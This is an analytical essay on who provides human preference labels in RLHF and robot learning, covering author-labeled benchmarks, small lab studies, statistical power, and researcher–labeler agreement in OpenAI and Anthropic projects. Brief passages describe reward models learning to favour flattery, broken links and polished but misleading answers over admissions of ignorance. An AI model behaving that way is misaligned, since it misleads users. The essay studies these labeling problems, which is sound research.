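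The researchers ran each training eight times with the same labels, and the results varied widely. On one Hopper dataset, the new model averaged 69 with a standard deviation of 34. This spread reflects randomness in training, not how much the scores would change if other people had labeled the clips.

The authors also taught Hopper to do a double backflip, in three rounds of 100 labels each. The simple reward model failed at this, which makes sense because a model that receives only the current state can't count rotations. The experiment shows that the new model can learn a goal that requires memory, but because the authors chose the goal, it is little evidence of how often users would want such goals. The number of labels has dropped from 900 to 300 since 2017, but this doesn't measure the benefit of the reward model because the learning algorithm had changed too.

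### How a few people's labels became a benchmark

Kim and colleagues released their labels, which others soon reused. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) used them for hopping and walking, and added new labels for other tasks under the same protocol. *PrefMMT* (2024) used them for the maze, walking and hopping. Its researchers collected labels for a further set of robot-arm tasks themselves, following the same procedure, and used 100 labels per task.

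Those newer labels have been reused too, by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in the robot-arm tests for *PrefMoE*. Their method is designed for labels that conflict because many people gave them, and they used crowdsourced labels for the other tasks. If only a few researchers labeled the arm clips, those tests provide little evidence of how the method handles labels from a crowd. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes some of its clip pairs from the 2023 collection, though a program labels most of them.

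Sharing labels makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, since every method learns from the same judgments, but it doesn't add any labelers. If four papers report gains on the same 500 Hopper labels, they have tested four algorithms on one small group's idea of good hopping. If that group was unusually harsh on unsteady landings, each new method that does well on the benchmark has learned to penalize them too, so agreement between the papers isn't independent confirmation.

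Later papers can also describe the labelers in less detail. Kim and colleagues stated that the domain experts were the authors. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, call the same data "small batches of expert feedback". This is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers that the experts had invented one of the methods under test. *Uni-RLHF* offers crowdsourced labels for 30 tasks as an alternative.

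### Rating one's own system

Authors have a clear idea of the goal, and because they watch hundreds of clips, they are also well placed to notice problems with the task itself, such as a reward that favors an upside-down simulated ant. A contractor with a two-sentence brief might assume the ant was meant to be upside down. Authors can also change the labeling criteria the same afternoon, which is convenient but risky in an experiment.

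An author's stake in the result matters more in some labeling tasks than in others. For training, Kim and colleagues labeled clips drawn at random from existing recordings, and all three reward models learned from the same answers. A labeler who wanted the new model to win had no simple way to help it, except by applying criteria that suited it. The authors later compared the finished agents with each other, a task in which a biased judge could favor one directly. They removed the names of the methods before judging, and they preferred the Preference Transformer's agents to those of both older models over 40 trials.

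This kind of blinding hides the model's name, but someone who has spent weeks watching one model's ants fall over in corners may still recognize them. The judges also skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally, which is sensible but left them to decide what counted as equal. An outsider with no stake in the results could have judged the same pairs in about an hour.

Labelers should also be blinded to the method when they label training data separately for each one. In *CLARIFY* (2025), a study of ambiguous comparisons, the authors labeled 1.5-second clips separately for each training run. Some runs had only 20 labels, so one doubtful choice made up 5% of the data. An author who knows which method she is training may try a little harder when labeling for her own. Mixing the pairs from all the runs into one queue in random order prevents this, because she can't tell which run an answer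 will go to.

Blinding can distort judgments. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, had 13 people, three of them co-authors of the study, compare human-written papers with AI-written ones. The researchers removed figures, appendices and references to hide which paper was which, and they acknowledge that this may have made some papers look incomplete, especially the human ones. Two people independently judged each of the 15 pairs, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.52. The researchers had picked the pairs on which the AI reviewers most favored AI-written papers, so the result is a check on extreme cases and not an estimate for papers in general.

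An author's stake matters less when the outcome doesn't depend on her opinion. Kim and colleagues scored their agents mainly by the benchmark's own reward or success rate, which no labeler could influence. But they also argue that this reward misses things people care about, so an agent that learned the authors' preferences perfectly might score lower as a result. Reporting both the benchmark score and a blinded judgment by outsiders would capture more than either alone.

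The usual remedy for criteria that fit the method too well is to set them before labeling starts and publish them with a date. Both *CLARIFY* and *Preference Transformer* include the written instructions, so readers can see what the labelers were looking for, but not whether the wording changed after the first results. Even criteria set in advance can favor a method if its inventors wrote them. A stronger test is to check whether the ranking of methods stays the same with labels from a different source. The synthetic labels in *Preference Transformer* served as such a test, and the new model passed it in the maze but not in walking and hopping.

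The small number of labelers is the easiest threat to reduce. Suppose a second person relabels 100 of an author's 500 pairs without seeing the author's answers, and the two agree on 80. If ties are rare, their chance-corrected agreement is 0.6, and the raw rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The relabeling would take perhaps ten minutes. The second labeler should come from outside the project, because colleagues may share the author's blind spots. But even colleagues don't always agree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the authors picked the same text out of four only about 60% of the time.

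Even when outsiders give the feedback, the interface can still show them the researchers' answer. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used five volunteers, who got a task description and a short practice round. The screen showed each clip's true score above the video, and the volunteers were supposed to consult it when a pair was ambiguous. The researchers note that most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, so they weren't simply copying the score. But the labels for ambiguous pairs are partly synthetic, because the score was meant to guide them.

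### How often authors are the labelers

No audit appears to have counted author labels in robot and game research, but some figures exist for language research. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Of the papers that gave any information about the evaluators' backgrounds, 13% used the papers' own authors. The other papers, 29% of the total, gave no such information, so the share of all 284 that used their own authors could be anywhere from 9% to 38%. The number of evaluators was missing from 23% of the papers, and the median was three in the rest.

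*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an audit of machine-learning papers in social computing, found that only a slim majority gave the number of labelers. Its researchers had the impression that small teams of labelers, usually two or three people, tended to be the papers' authors or people those authors had recruited directly.

Reporting looks better in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers. For 90% of the tasks, the paper gave some indication of where the labelers came from. Mei and colleagues had found that 65% of papers did not mention a recruitment platform, but the two results are compatible, because a paper that mentions "three students" gives a source but no platform. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention human labeling,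 which probably describe it more fully than most.

Even careful readers have trouble working out who did the labeling. When two people independently coded where the labelers in a sample of papers came from, they agreed 66% of the time, and the AI model matched the final human answer 59% of the time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers evaluating a model's output leave out more about labeler recruitment, training and quality control than papers creating a dataset. Authors are also likely to have the greatest stake in the results of those evaluations.

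Mei and colleagues suggest a one-paragraph disclosure template and fill it in for their own audit, stating that the five people who coded the papers were also the study's authors.

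## Small studies with participants in the room

Researchers can avoid judging their own system by inviting other people to do it. The survey that distinguishes the three settings gives a driving experiment as its example of an in-person study. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, recruited 15 people with driver's licenses and showed them pairs of simulated drives. In every drive, a red car moved from the right lane to the middle one, and the participant chose how a blue robot car should drive near it. (Katz and colleagues don't say where the participants sat, so the in-person label rests on the survey.)

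Each person judged 175 pairs. A program chose the first 100 based on their earlier answers, so everyone saw different ones. The other 75 were the same for everyone and served as a test. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each person on 70 of the first 100 answers and used the remaining 30 to choose among versions of it. Earlier work had scored drives on four hand-designed measures: staying in lane, keeping speed, pointing straight ahead and avoiding the other car. Katz and colleagues added a fifth, which a small neural network learned from the person's answers.

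The fifth measure improved predictions of the test answers for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. If those are percentage points, the smallest gain is only one or two answers out of 75, which is weak evidence that the measure helped that person. The pattern across people is much stronger evidence, because if each person had been equally likely to gain or lose, at least 14 of the 15 would have gained in only about one in 2,000 experiments. The exception was the person whose answers the four original measures already predicted best.

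The researchers also computed the best drive according to each person's model. With four measures, the drives were nearly identical for all but one person. With five, the drives varied more, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided a collision. Some of this variation may be error from fitting a network to 70 answers. Showing people their own drives alongside other people's would have helped to test this.

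### A robot that only seemed to learn

Wang, Wang and colleagues studied physical corrections instead of comparisons in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). Sixty people from a university community each watched a robot arm place colored shapes in matching holes 64 times. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed preset paths until someone moved it, and everyone received the maximum pay. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

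The researchers wanted participants to take as much care as they would when training a real robot. The preset paths also let the researchers control the robot's skill. It headed for the right hole in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. A robot that learned would have improved more with better teachers, so its skill would have depended partly on the feedback under study. The researchers also used three levels of how clearly the arm's movement revealed its goal, which left 10 people in each of the six conditions.

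Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the good robot and step in later than with the poor one. But when the arm took the most direct path, people stopped the good robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.3. The researchers suggest that people hold a skilled robot to a higher standard than a clumsy one. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's very small p-values imply, because the analysis treats 1,950 corrections as independent although each person made about 32 of them. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

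The paper also reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures but only 2.8% of the good robot's, which doesn't fit its other figures. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of 64 trials. Missing 11.3% of those would leave about five failures among at most 21 uncorrected trials, or roughly 25%, but the paper puts that share at 4.1%. The numbers do fit if the two measures were accidentally swapped. People would then have missed about 4% of the poor robot's failures and 7% of the good robot's, a difference in the direction the researchers had originally predicted. The reported rates of unnecessary corrections, 9.8% for the good robot and 2.0% for the poor one, may have the same problem.

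Nobody trained a robot on these corrections, so the effect their mistakes would have had is unknown. The robot's skill also stayed the same throughout. A robot that learns should improve, and people may become stricter as it does. People may also stop trying if they repeatedly fix the same error without any effect, which is less likely when training works.

### Ranking and demonstrating

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, had 14 university students teach two real robots: an arm that handed over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot that gestured to show happiness, sadness or anger. The students repeatedly ranked three movements from worst to best while one of three algorithms chose what to show next. An older algorithm showed the most informative movements, which were often mediocre. Another moved toward movements the student had ranked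 highly, but its options looked alike. The researchers' new algorithm was designed to offer good options that were easy to tell apart.

On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the new algorithm 5.18 for adapting to them, compared with 4.69 and 4.48 for the other two. They also ranked it first on average, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the robots had learned the right preferences, so these results are evidence about the experience of teaching the robots.

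In Hou and Eiben (2025), *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, 26 people recruited on a campus used a joystick to show a simulated arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. For half of them, the robot requested demonstrations that started near the goal and gradually moved farther away. For the other half, it requested demonstrations in situations where an older method judged it to be uncertain. The median number of failed attempts was 5 in the first group and 11 in the second. Everyone in the first group also finished sooner than anyone in the second, though starting near the goal leaves less distance to push the cube.

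Afterwards, participants chose their own starting positions. Robots trained on these later demonstrations had a median success rate of 90% in the easy-to-hard group and 0% in the other. Hou and Eiben take this as evidence of better teaching, but the two groups' robots used different learning algorithms. The new algorithm did better even when both algorithms learned from a single expert's demonstrations, so much of the gap may come from the algorithm. Training robots on both groups' demonstrations with the same algorithm would separate the two explanations.

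### What presence adds

An experimenter in the room can let people practice until they understand the task. Wang and colleagues' participants moved the arm freely, watched one success and one failure, and then supervised two similar trials themselves. Hou and Eiben had people practice with the joystick until they succeeded five times in a row or five minutes had passed. Remote workers can do a practice round too, but researchers have a harder time seeing why a worker is failing.

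Researchers can also find problems with their setup. Dennler and colleagues learned from a pilot study that people needed a way to return to movements they had seen earlier, so they added a box labeled "Favorite". Many of Hou and Eiben's participants complained about the joystick, which suggested that the workload ratings reflected the controls more than the learning method. Interviews can reveal such problems systematically. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), the researchers interviewed all 32 participants and compared their answers with the statistical results.

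Some feedback requires physical contact, which a labeler watching a video can't feel. Wang and colleagues measured how hard people pushed the robot arm, and found that people who pushed harder tended to correct it slightly more precisely. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot arm wiped ground coffee off people's arms and legs to simulate a bed bath, and the participants told it when the contact was uncomfortable.

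The experimenter also knows that the person who signed up gave the answers, which rules out bots and shared accounts but not inattention.

### Wanting to please, and other costs

People in an experiment often try to help the researcher by giving the answer they think she wants. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. In one experiment, the interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and said that one of them used her new video player. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that phone to the other, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Rickshaw drivers interviewed by the foreigner preferred her video even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

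The gap in status between a foreign researcher and a rickshaw driver is unusually wide, and most experimenters don't tell participants which product is the interviewer's. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave people cues about the hypothesis. On average, responses shifted toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect that varied a lot between studies. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), participants who were told the hypothesis had different ideas about the study's purpose but behaved no differently. People might feel less pressure when no experimenter is watching, but the result could also be due to the different tasks, which included a money-sharing game and a moral dilemma.

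In robot studies, participants' wish to please the researcher is a bigger problem for ratings than for labels. A participant who guesses that the second algorithm is the researcher's own can easily give it a 7 for ease of use. It is harder to please the experimenter by choosing between two cup handovers when neither is an apparent favorite. To make guessing harder, Dennler and colleagues hid the algorithms' names. Wang and colleagues' experimenter waited behind a curtain during the trials, watching by webcam with an emergency-stop button within reach. This gave participants some privacy, though they knew someone was there.

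Students are easy to recruit but often differ from the people who will use the system. Ten of Hou and Eiben's 26 participants had extensive experience with machine learning. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited mobility, who might benefit most from a robot that hands them things, could need different ways to give rankings. The eight participants in *PrioriTouch* had no visible mobility limitations and practiced acting as if they did. Seven of them preferred the new control method, but people who can pull an arm away may judge a robot's touch differently from people who can't. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), the researchers recruited intended users, 10 adults with severe physical impairments, through a disability registry, but these participants watched videos instead of having direct contact with the robot.

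Long sessions tire people, and what they see early affects how they judge what comes later. *CRED* (2026) limited its study to three conditions to avoid fatigue. People can also improve with practice, and Wang and colleagues found more missed corrections in the first half of a session than in the second. When each person tries several methods, researchers usually vary the order so that no method always benefits from coming last. Three methods can come in six orders, so a study with 12 people has only two for each order. Four methods can come in 24 orders, more than most small studies can cover.

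### What 12 or 60 people can detect

The cost of few participants can be calculated. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *Reporting Power Analyses* describes a calculation that starts from the number of participants and solves for the smallest effect they can reveal. When each person tries both of two methods, a good approximation at the usual 5% significance level is

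$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect is measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings. The formula gives 0.81 for 12 people and 0.36 for 60. The exact figures are higher, at 0.89 and 0.37, because a small sample also makes the estimate of that standard deviation uncertain.

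If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.89 means that about 81% of people would rate one method above the other, and an effect of 0.37 means that about 64% would. A study of 12 people can therefore reliably detect only a large majority preference, while a study of 60 can detect a moderate one.

A study's design matters as much as its number of participants. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) shows that detecting an effect of 0.46 takes 40 people if everyone tries both methods, but 152 if each person tries only one. The first design needs fewer people because it compares a harsh rater with herself rather than with a more generous stranger.

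| Design | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 12 people try both methods | 0.89 |
| 14 people try both, as in Dennler and colleagues' comparisons | 0.81 |
| 60 people try both | 0.37 |
| 13 people per method, as in Hou and Eiben | 1.15 |
| 30 people per level of robot skill, as in Wang and colleagues | 0.74 |
| 10 people per condition, as in Wang and colleagues | 1.3 |

Researchers who run small studies often conclude that two methods don't differ when they only failed to find a significant difference. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, which means that 69% of people would rate one method higher. Researchers would miss this effect about 65% of the time with 12 people and about 3% of the time with 60.

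Hou and Eiben found no significant difference on a workload questionnaire and conclude that their method imposes the same workload as the older one. But the median rating for time pressure was 5 in one group and 15 in the other, and groups of 13 can reliably reveal only very large effects. The data are compatible with equal workloads and also with quite different ones. (For effort, the averages were 9.70 and 9.77, which looks more like equality, but the ratings varied so much that even this is weak evidence.)

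Dennler and colleagues make a similar inference about ease of use. The new algorithm scored 5.50 and the informative one 5.13, not a significant difference. They conclude that people find ranking easy as long as the options look different, even if the robot doesn't seem to improve. But the gap of 0.37 is more than half the size of the significant gap of 0.63 between the new algorithm and the one whose options looked alike. A safer conclusion is that a study of 14 people couldn't settle whether visible improvement also makes ranking easier.

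To support a claim of "no difference", researchers can decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data rule it out. Dennler and colleagues did this in their simulations, choosing a margin of 0.03 and showing that their algorithm was not worse by more than that. In studies with people, a confidence interval gives a quick check. Suppose people rate two interfaces on a seven-point scale, and the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If 12 people rate the interfaces equal on average, the 95% interval still runs from almost one point worse to almost one point better. With 60 people, it shrinks to about 0.4 points either way, which might be small enough to call the interfaces equivalent for practical purposes.

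Positive results from small studies need caution too. With 12 people, a difference must be about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, any significant result in the same direction will be at least twice the true size. The first published test of a new interface is therefore likely to overstate its benefit.

Bartlett and colleagues found 68 experiments at two recent robotics conferences, only five of which included a power analysis. They want researchers to report their study's power and limit their claims accordingly, but they don't think every study must reach 80% power, since some groups of people are hard to recruit. Small samples are common in research on people and computers generally. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites an earlier count in which the median study at a leading conference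 had 20 participants. If all 20 try both methods, the study can reliably detect only effect sizes of 0.66 or larger.

### Testing an interface or collecting a training set

Many in-person studies ask people for preferences without trying to learn what those people want. In *CRED*, participants chose between two robot routes six times per task. They were told that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy. The researchers wrote these instructions to define a correct reward that they could compare with the learned one. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants saw three examples of the desired behavior, then answered 10 comparisons for each of two tasks. The answers in both studies show how well a method conveys a goal the researchers chose, so a robot trained on them would learn the researchers' preferences, with the participants' mistakes added.

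Katz and colleagues needed the drivers' own preferences, with no answer fixed in advance, so they had no true reward to compare with. They instead tested each model on more answers from the same driver. This test shows whether the model predicts the driver's choices, but not whether the driver read the screen correctly.

The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* also supplied real training labels, and no volunteer labeled the same run twice. One run may therefore go better than another because a different person labeled it. Having several people label the same pairs would show how much the labeler affects the results.

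To compare interfaces, researchers need enough people to detect a difference, though six or ten answers from each may be enough. To train a robot for one person, they need many answers from that person and none from anyone else. Katz and colleagues' 100 training comparisons per driver suit this kind of individual training. They hope to pool the data later to learn a measure that works for all drivers, but because the 1,500 answers come from only 15 people, they would be equivalent to far fewer independent answers for that goal.

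## Agreement between researchers and remote labelers in language-model training

Training a language model takes far more labels than a few dozen people in a room can give, so most projects hire remote workers. The researchers then have to check whether these workers judge text as the researchers would. Between 2019 and 2022, three projects at OpenAI and one at Anthropic published agreement rates from 38% to 77%. The projects asked different questions and compared different pairs of people, so comparing the raw rates can be misleading.

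### 2019: a vendor supplies the labels

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI researchers bought labels from the data company Scale AI. In one task, labelers read a passage from a book and picked the happiest of four continuations. In another, they picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers gave Scale short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves.

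Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these questions in with the real ones as a test and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. It only sometimes checked the work against the researchers' own answers. If the trusted labelers had misunderstood the task in the same way, a freelancer who shared the misunderstanding would have passed.

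The model also trained on new labels as they came in, so the reward model sometimes learned from a poor worker's answers before Scale caught that worker. In one run, a software bug reversed the reward. Labelers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward taught the model to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeler stop a run that is going wrong.

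After the project, two of the authors labeled a sample of 100 questions that five labelers had already answered:

| Who is compared | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but its appendix, the source of this table, gives them as the agreement between pairs of labelers. The appendix is probably right, since it lists every pairing with its margin of error. The main text's version implies that labelers came closer to the authors on summaries than on the other task, but the appendix shows the opposite.

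The appendix figures also hint at the kind of error. If labelers differed from the authors only in making more random mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options, the chance-corrected agreement between an author and a labeler would be the square root of the product of two other corrected figures, author-author agreement and labeler-labeler agreement. For continuations, that is √(0.17 × 0.49) = 0.29, or a raw rate of 47%, close to the observed 44%. For summaries, it is √(0.28 × 0.48) = 0.37, or a raw rate of 52%, but the observed rate was only 38% (±5 points). The sample is small, but labelers seem to have shared a standard for summaries that the authors didn't have.

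Labelers may have been judging summaries by whether the text was copied from the source. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers had told them to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking mainly for copying is quick. The researchers concluded that labelers had been judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

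### 2020: the researchers train the labelers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close the gap between researchers' and labelers' judgments of Reddit summaries. They sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the labels before training. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

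The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few labelers before writing instructions for everyone else. During paid training, new labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes talked through disagreements on video calls.

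Before seeing the Reddit post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This brings out ambiguities that someone who has just read the post would miss. To check whether the labelers' standards were drifting, the researchers included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one basic model in most batches. The share of wins for each side stayed roughly constant.

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both figures cover only summaries from the model for which the researchers had labeled the most pairs. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers on an estimated 73% of comparisons, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers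 on the easiest.

A labeler's highest possible rate of agreement with a researcher is well below 100%. If two researchers make independent errors and agree on 73% of comparisons, each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect labeler would agree with either of them about 84% of the time. When researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion may have caught oversights, or one researcher may have persuaded the other.

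Taking the majority choice of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers' own labels, from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' errors had been independent, agreement would have reached about 78%, so much of the remaining disagreement was probably random. The researchers still collected only one label for most comparisons, because they preferred to cover more comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked an apparent labeling failure. When judging news summaries, their labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary, just as Scale's had. The researchers went through 143 of these judgments and looked closely at the 20 with the strongest preference for the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The labelers had good reasons for their preference,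 and the 2019 labelers' preference for copied sentences in news summaries was probably partly reasonable too.

In 2019, labelers preferred a Reddit post's opening sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly. The 2020 researchers had filtered the posts, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect this reversal if the earlier labelers had been using a shortcut that training and feedback later removed.

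### 2022: a screening test for contractors

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. For this project, known as InstructGPT, they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- flagging text that was toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise sensitive, which the researchers compared with their own flags
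- ranking several answers to a prompt, which they compared with their own rankings
- writing answers to sensitive prompts, which they graded from 1 to 7
- saying which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, though these cutoffs were flexible. Because they could not legally hire by demographic traits, they included the fourth part to help them build a team that could recognize what would offend many groups.

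The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare these rates with the 73% agreement between pairs of researchers in 2020, which was measured on a different task. They report no rate of agreement between researchers and labelers for the labels they trained on.

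Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more, and the gap is too large to be explained by the margins of error, which are about 1.5 points each. The paper doesn't establish that the two groups judged the same outputs, so the gap doesn't show that screening reduced agreement. People selected for noticing many kinds of offense might also weigh more considerations and so disagree more. Still, the figures are no evidence that screening made labelers more consistent.

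The researchers changed the contractors' instructions during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labeling for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the instructions at both stages could therefore label the same pair of answers in opposite ways. The researchers also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to guess how somebody would use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group.

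To get more comparisons from each prompt, the researchers had labelers rank between four and nine answers. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, but all 36 reflect one person's reading of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together solved the overfitting, but most comparisons still had only one labeler.

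### 2022: workers chosen for their writing

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did not select labelers for agreement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The labelers chatted with a model about whatever they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

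Many of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the early data, so the researchers read samples of their conversations, kept the workers whose conversations were most sophisticated and varied, and invited them to a chat channel. The researchers guessed that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also judge replies better. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similarly light way.

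When the researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers on only about 63% of them. They suspect the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The researchers had tried ordinary quality checks, but these didn't work well for open-ended chats. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, agreement between writer and reviewer was a poor measure of conversation quality. Someone who discusses a hard subject with a capable model has to choose between two replies of similar quality, so they get a lower agreement score than someone who asks for a pancake recipe. Filtering by agreement would have removed some of the workers with the most interesting conversations.

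The worker also knows what she meant by her question, while a researcher reading the transcript has to guess, which is a reason to trust her label over the researcher's. But Lambert describes a worry, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, that people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward flattery. Having someone else judge the replies would avoid this, but it makes live conversations impractical because the chat can't continue until that person chooses.

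The workers agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time, but their labels were still useful for training. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another study. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because training averaged out much of the workers' random error.

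However, workers shared some bad habits. They often preferred replies with broken web links, although the researchers had told them to reward only honest answers. On the test comparisons, the reward model's three most confident mistakes all favored a polished but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. The workers' habits may have caused these mistakes, but in the worst one, researchers had written the misleading answer, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from AI models.

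### The figures on one scale

The table puts the four projects on the chance-corrected scale.

| Project and task | Who is compared | Raw rate | Assumed chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, happiest continuation | Two labelers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Author and labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | Two authors | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
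| | Author and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Two labelers, whole training set | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 2022, InstructGPT | Two screened labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened labelers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2022, Anthropic chats | Researcher and worker | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

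Researchers agreed with each other on about 61% of four-way choices in the 2019 paper and 73% of two-way choices in the 2020 paper. Corrected for chance, both figures are near 0.5, so the researchers were about as consistent in 2019 as in 2020. Labelers' corrected agreement with researchers on Reddit summaries, however, rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The training and the chat room probably account for much of this increase, but several other things changed at the same time.

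The 2019 labelers chose the best of four texts, which often meant deciding between two close contenders, and the correction for chance doesn't adjust for that difficulty. The 2020 researchers also left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, and those tend to be the hard ones. If those were 10% of the comparisons, and people forced to choose would have agreed on half of them, the 77% would fall to 74% and the corrected figure would fall from 0.54 to 0.49. The Anthropic researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences too, so near-ties don't explain why their figure is only 63%.

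InstructGPT's labelers could mark answers as tied, and if ties counted as a third option, chance agreement would be below 50%. If labelers called 10% of pairs tied and split the rest evenly between the two answers, random labels would agree 41.5% of the time, and the screened group's chance-corrected agreement would be 0.53 instead of 0.45.

Even agreement rates from one project may come from different labelers and items. For the model on which Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% agreement between researchers and labelers, pairs of labelers agreed 69% of the time. If everyone had made independent errors, researchers and labelers would have agreed on about 71% of the comparisons, between the rates for two labelers and two researchers. The measured 77% may be luck, or the researchers may have happened to label easier comparisons or ones that better labelers had answered.

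### Selecting for agreement

A project that keeps only labelers who agree with the researchers on a screening test will report higher agreement, partly because some labelers pass by luck. Suppose the test has 50 questions with two possible answers each, and the passing score is 75%. A candidate whose true agreement rate is 70% has a 22% chance of passing. Some labelers who pass will therefore agree less often on the real work, so a project should measure agreement again on new questions.

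Even when labelers consistently agree with researchers, their labels may not be accurate. If the researchers are wrong on 10 of 100 test questions, a candidate who answers every question correctly scores 90% for agreement, while one who makes only the same 10 mistakes scores 100%. This doesn't matter if labelers are meant to reproduce the researchers' judgments, as in the 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues, which defined a good summary by the researchers' judgment. But they add that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and projects should hire labelers from the groups the model will affect.

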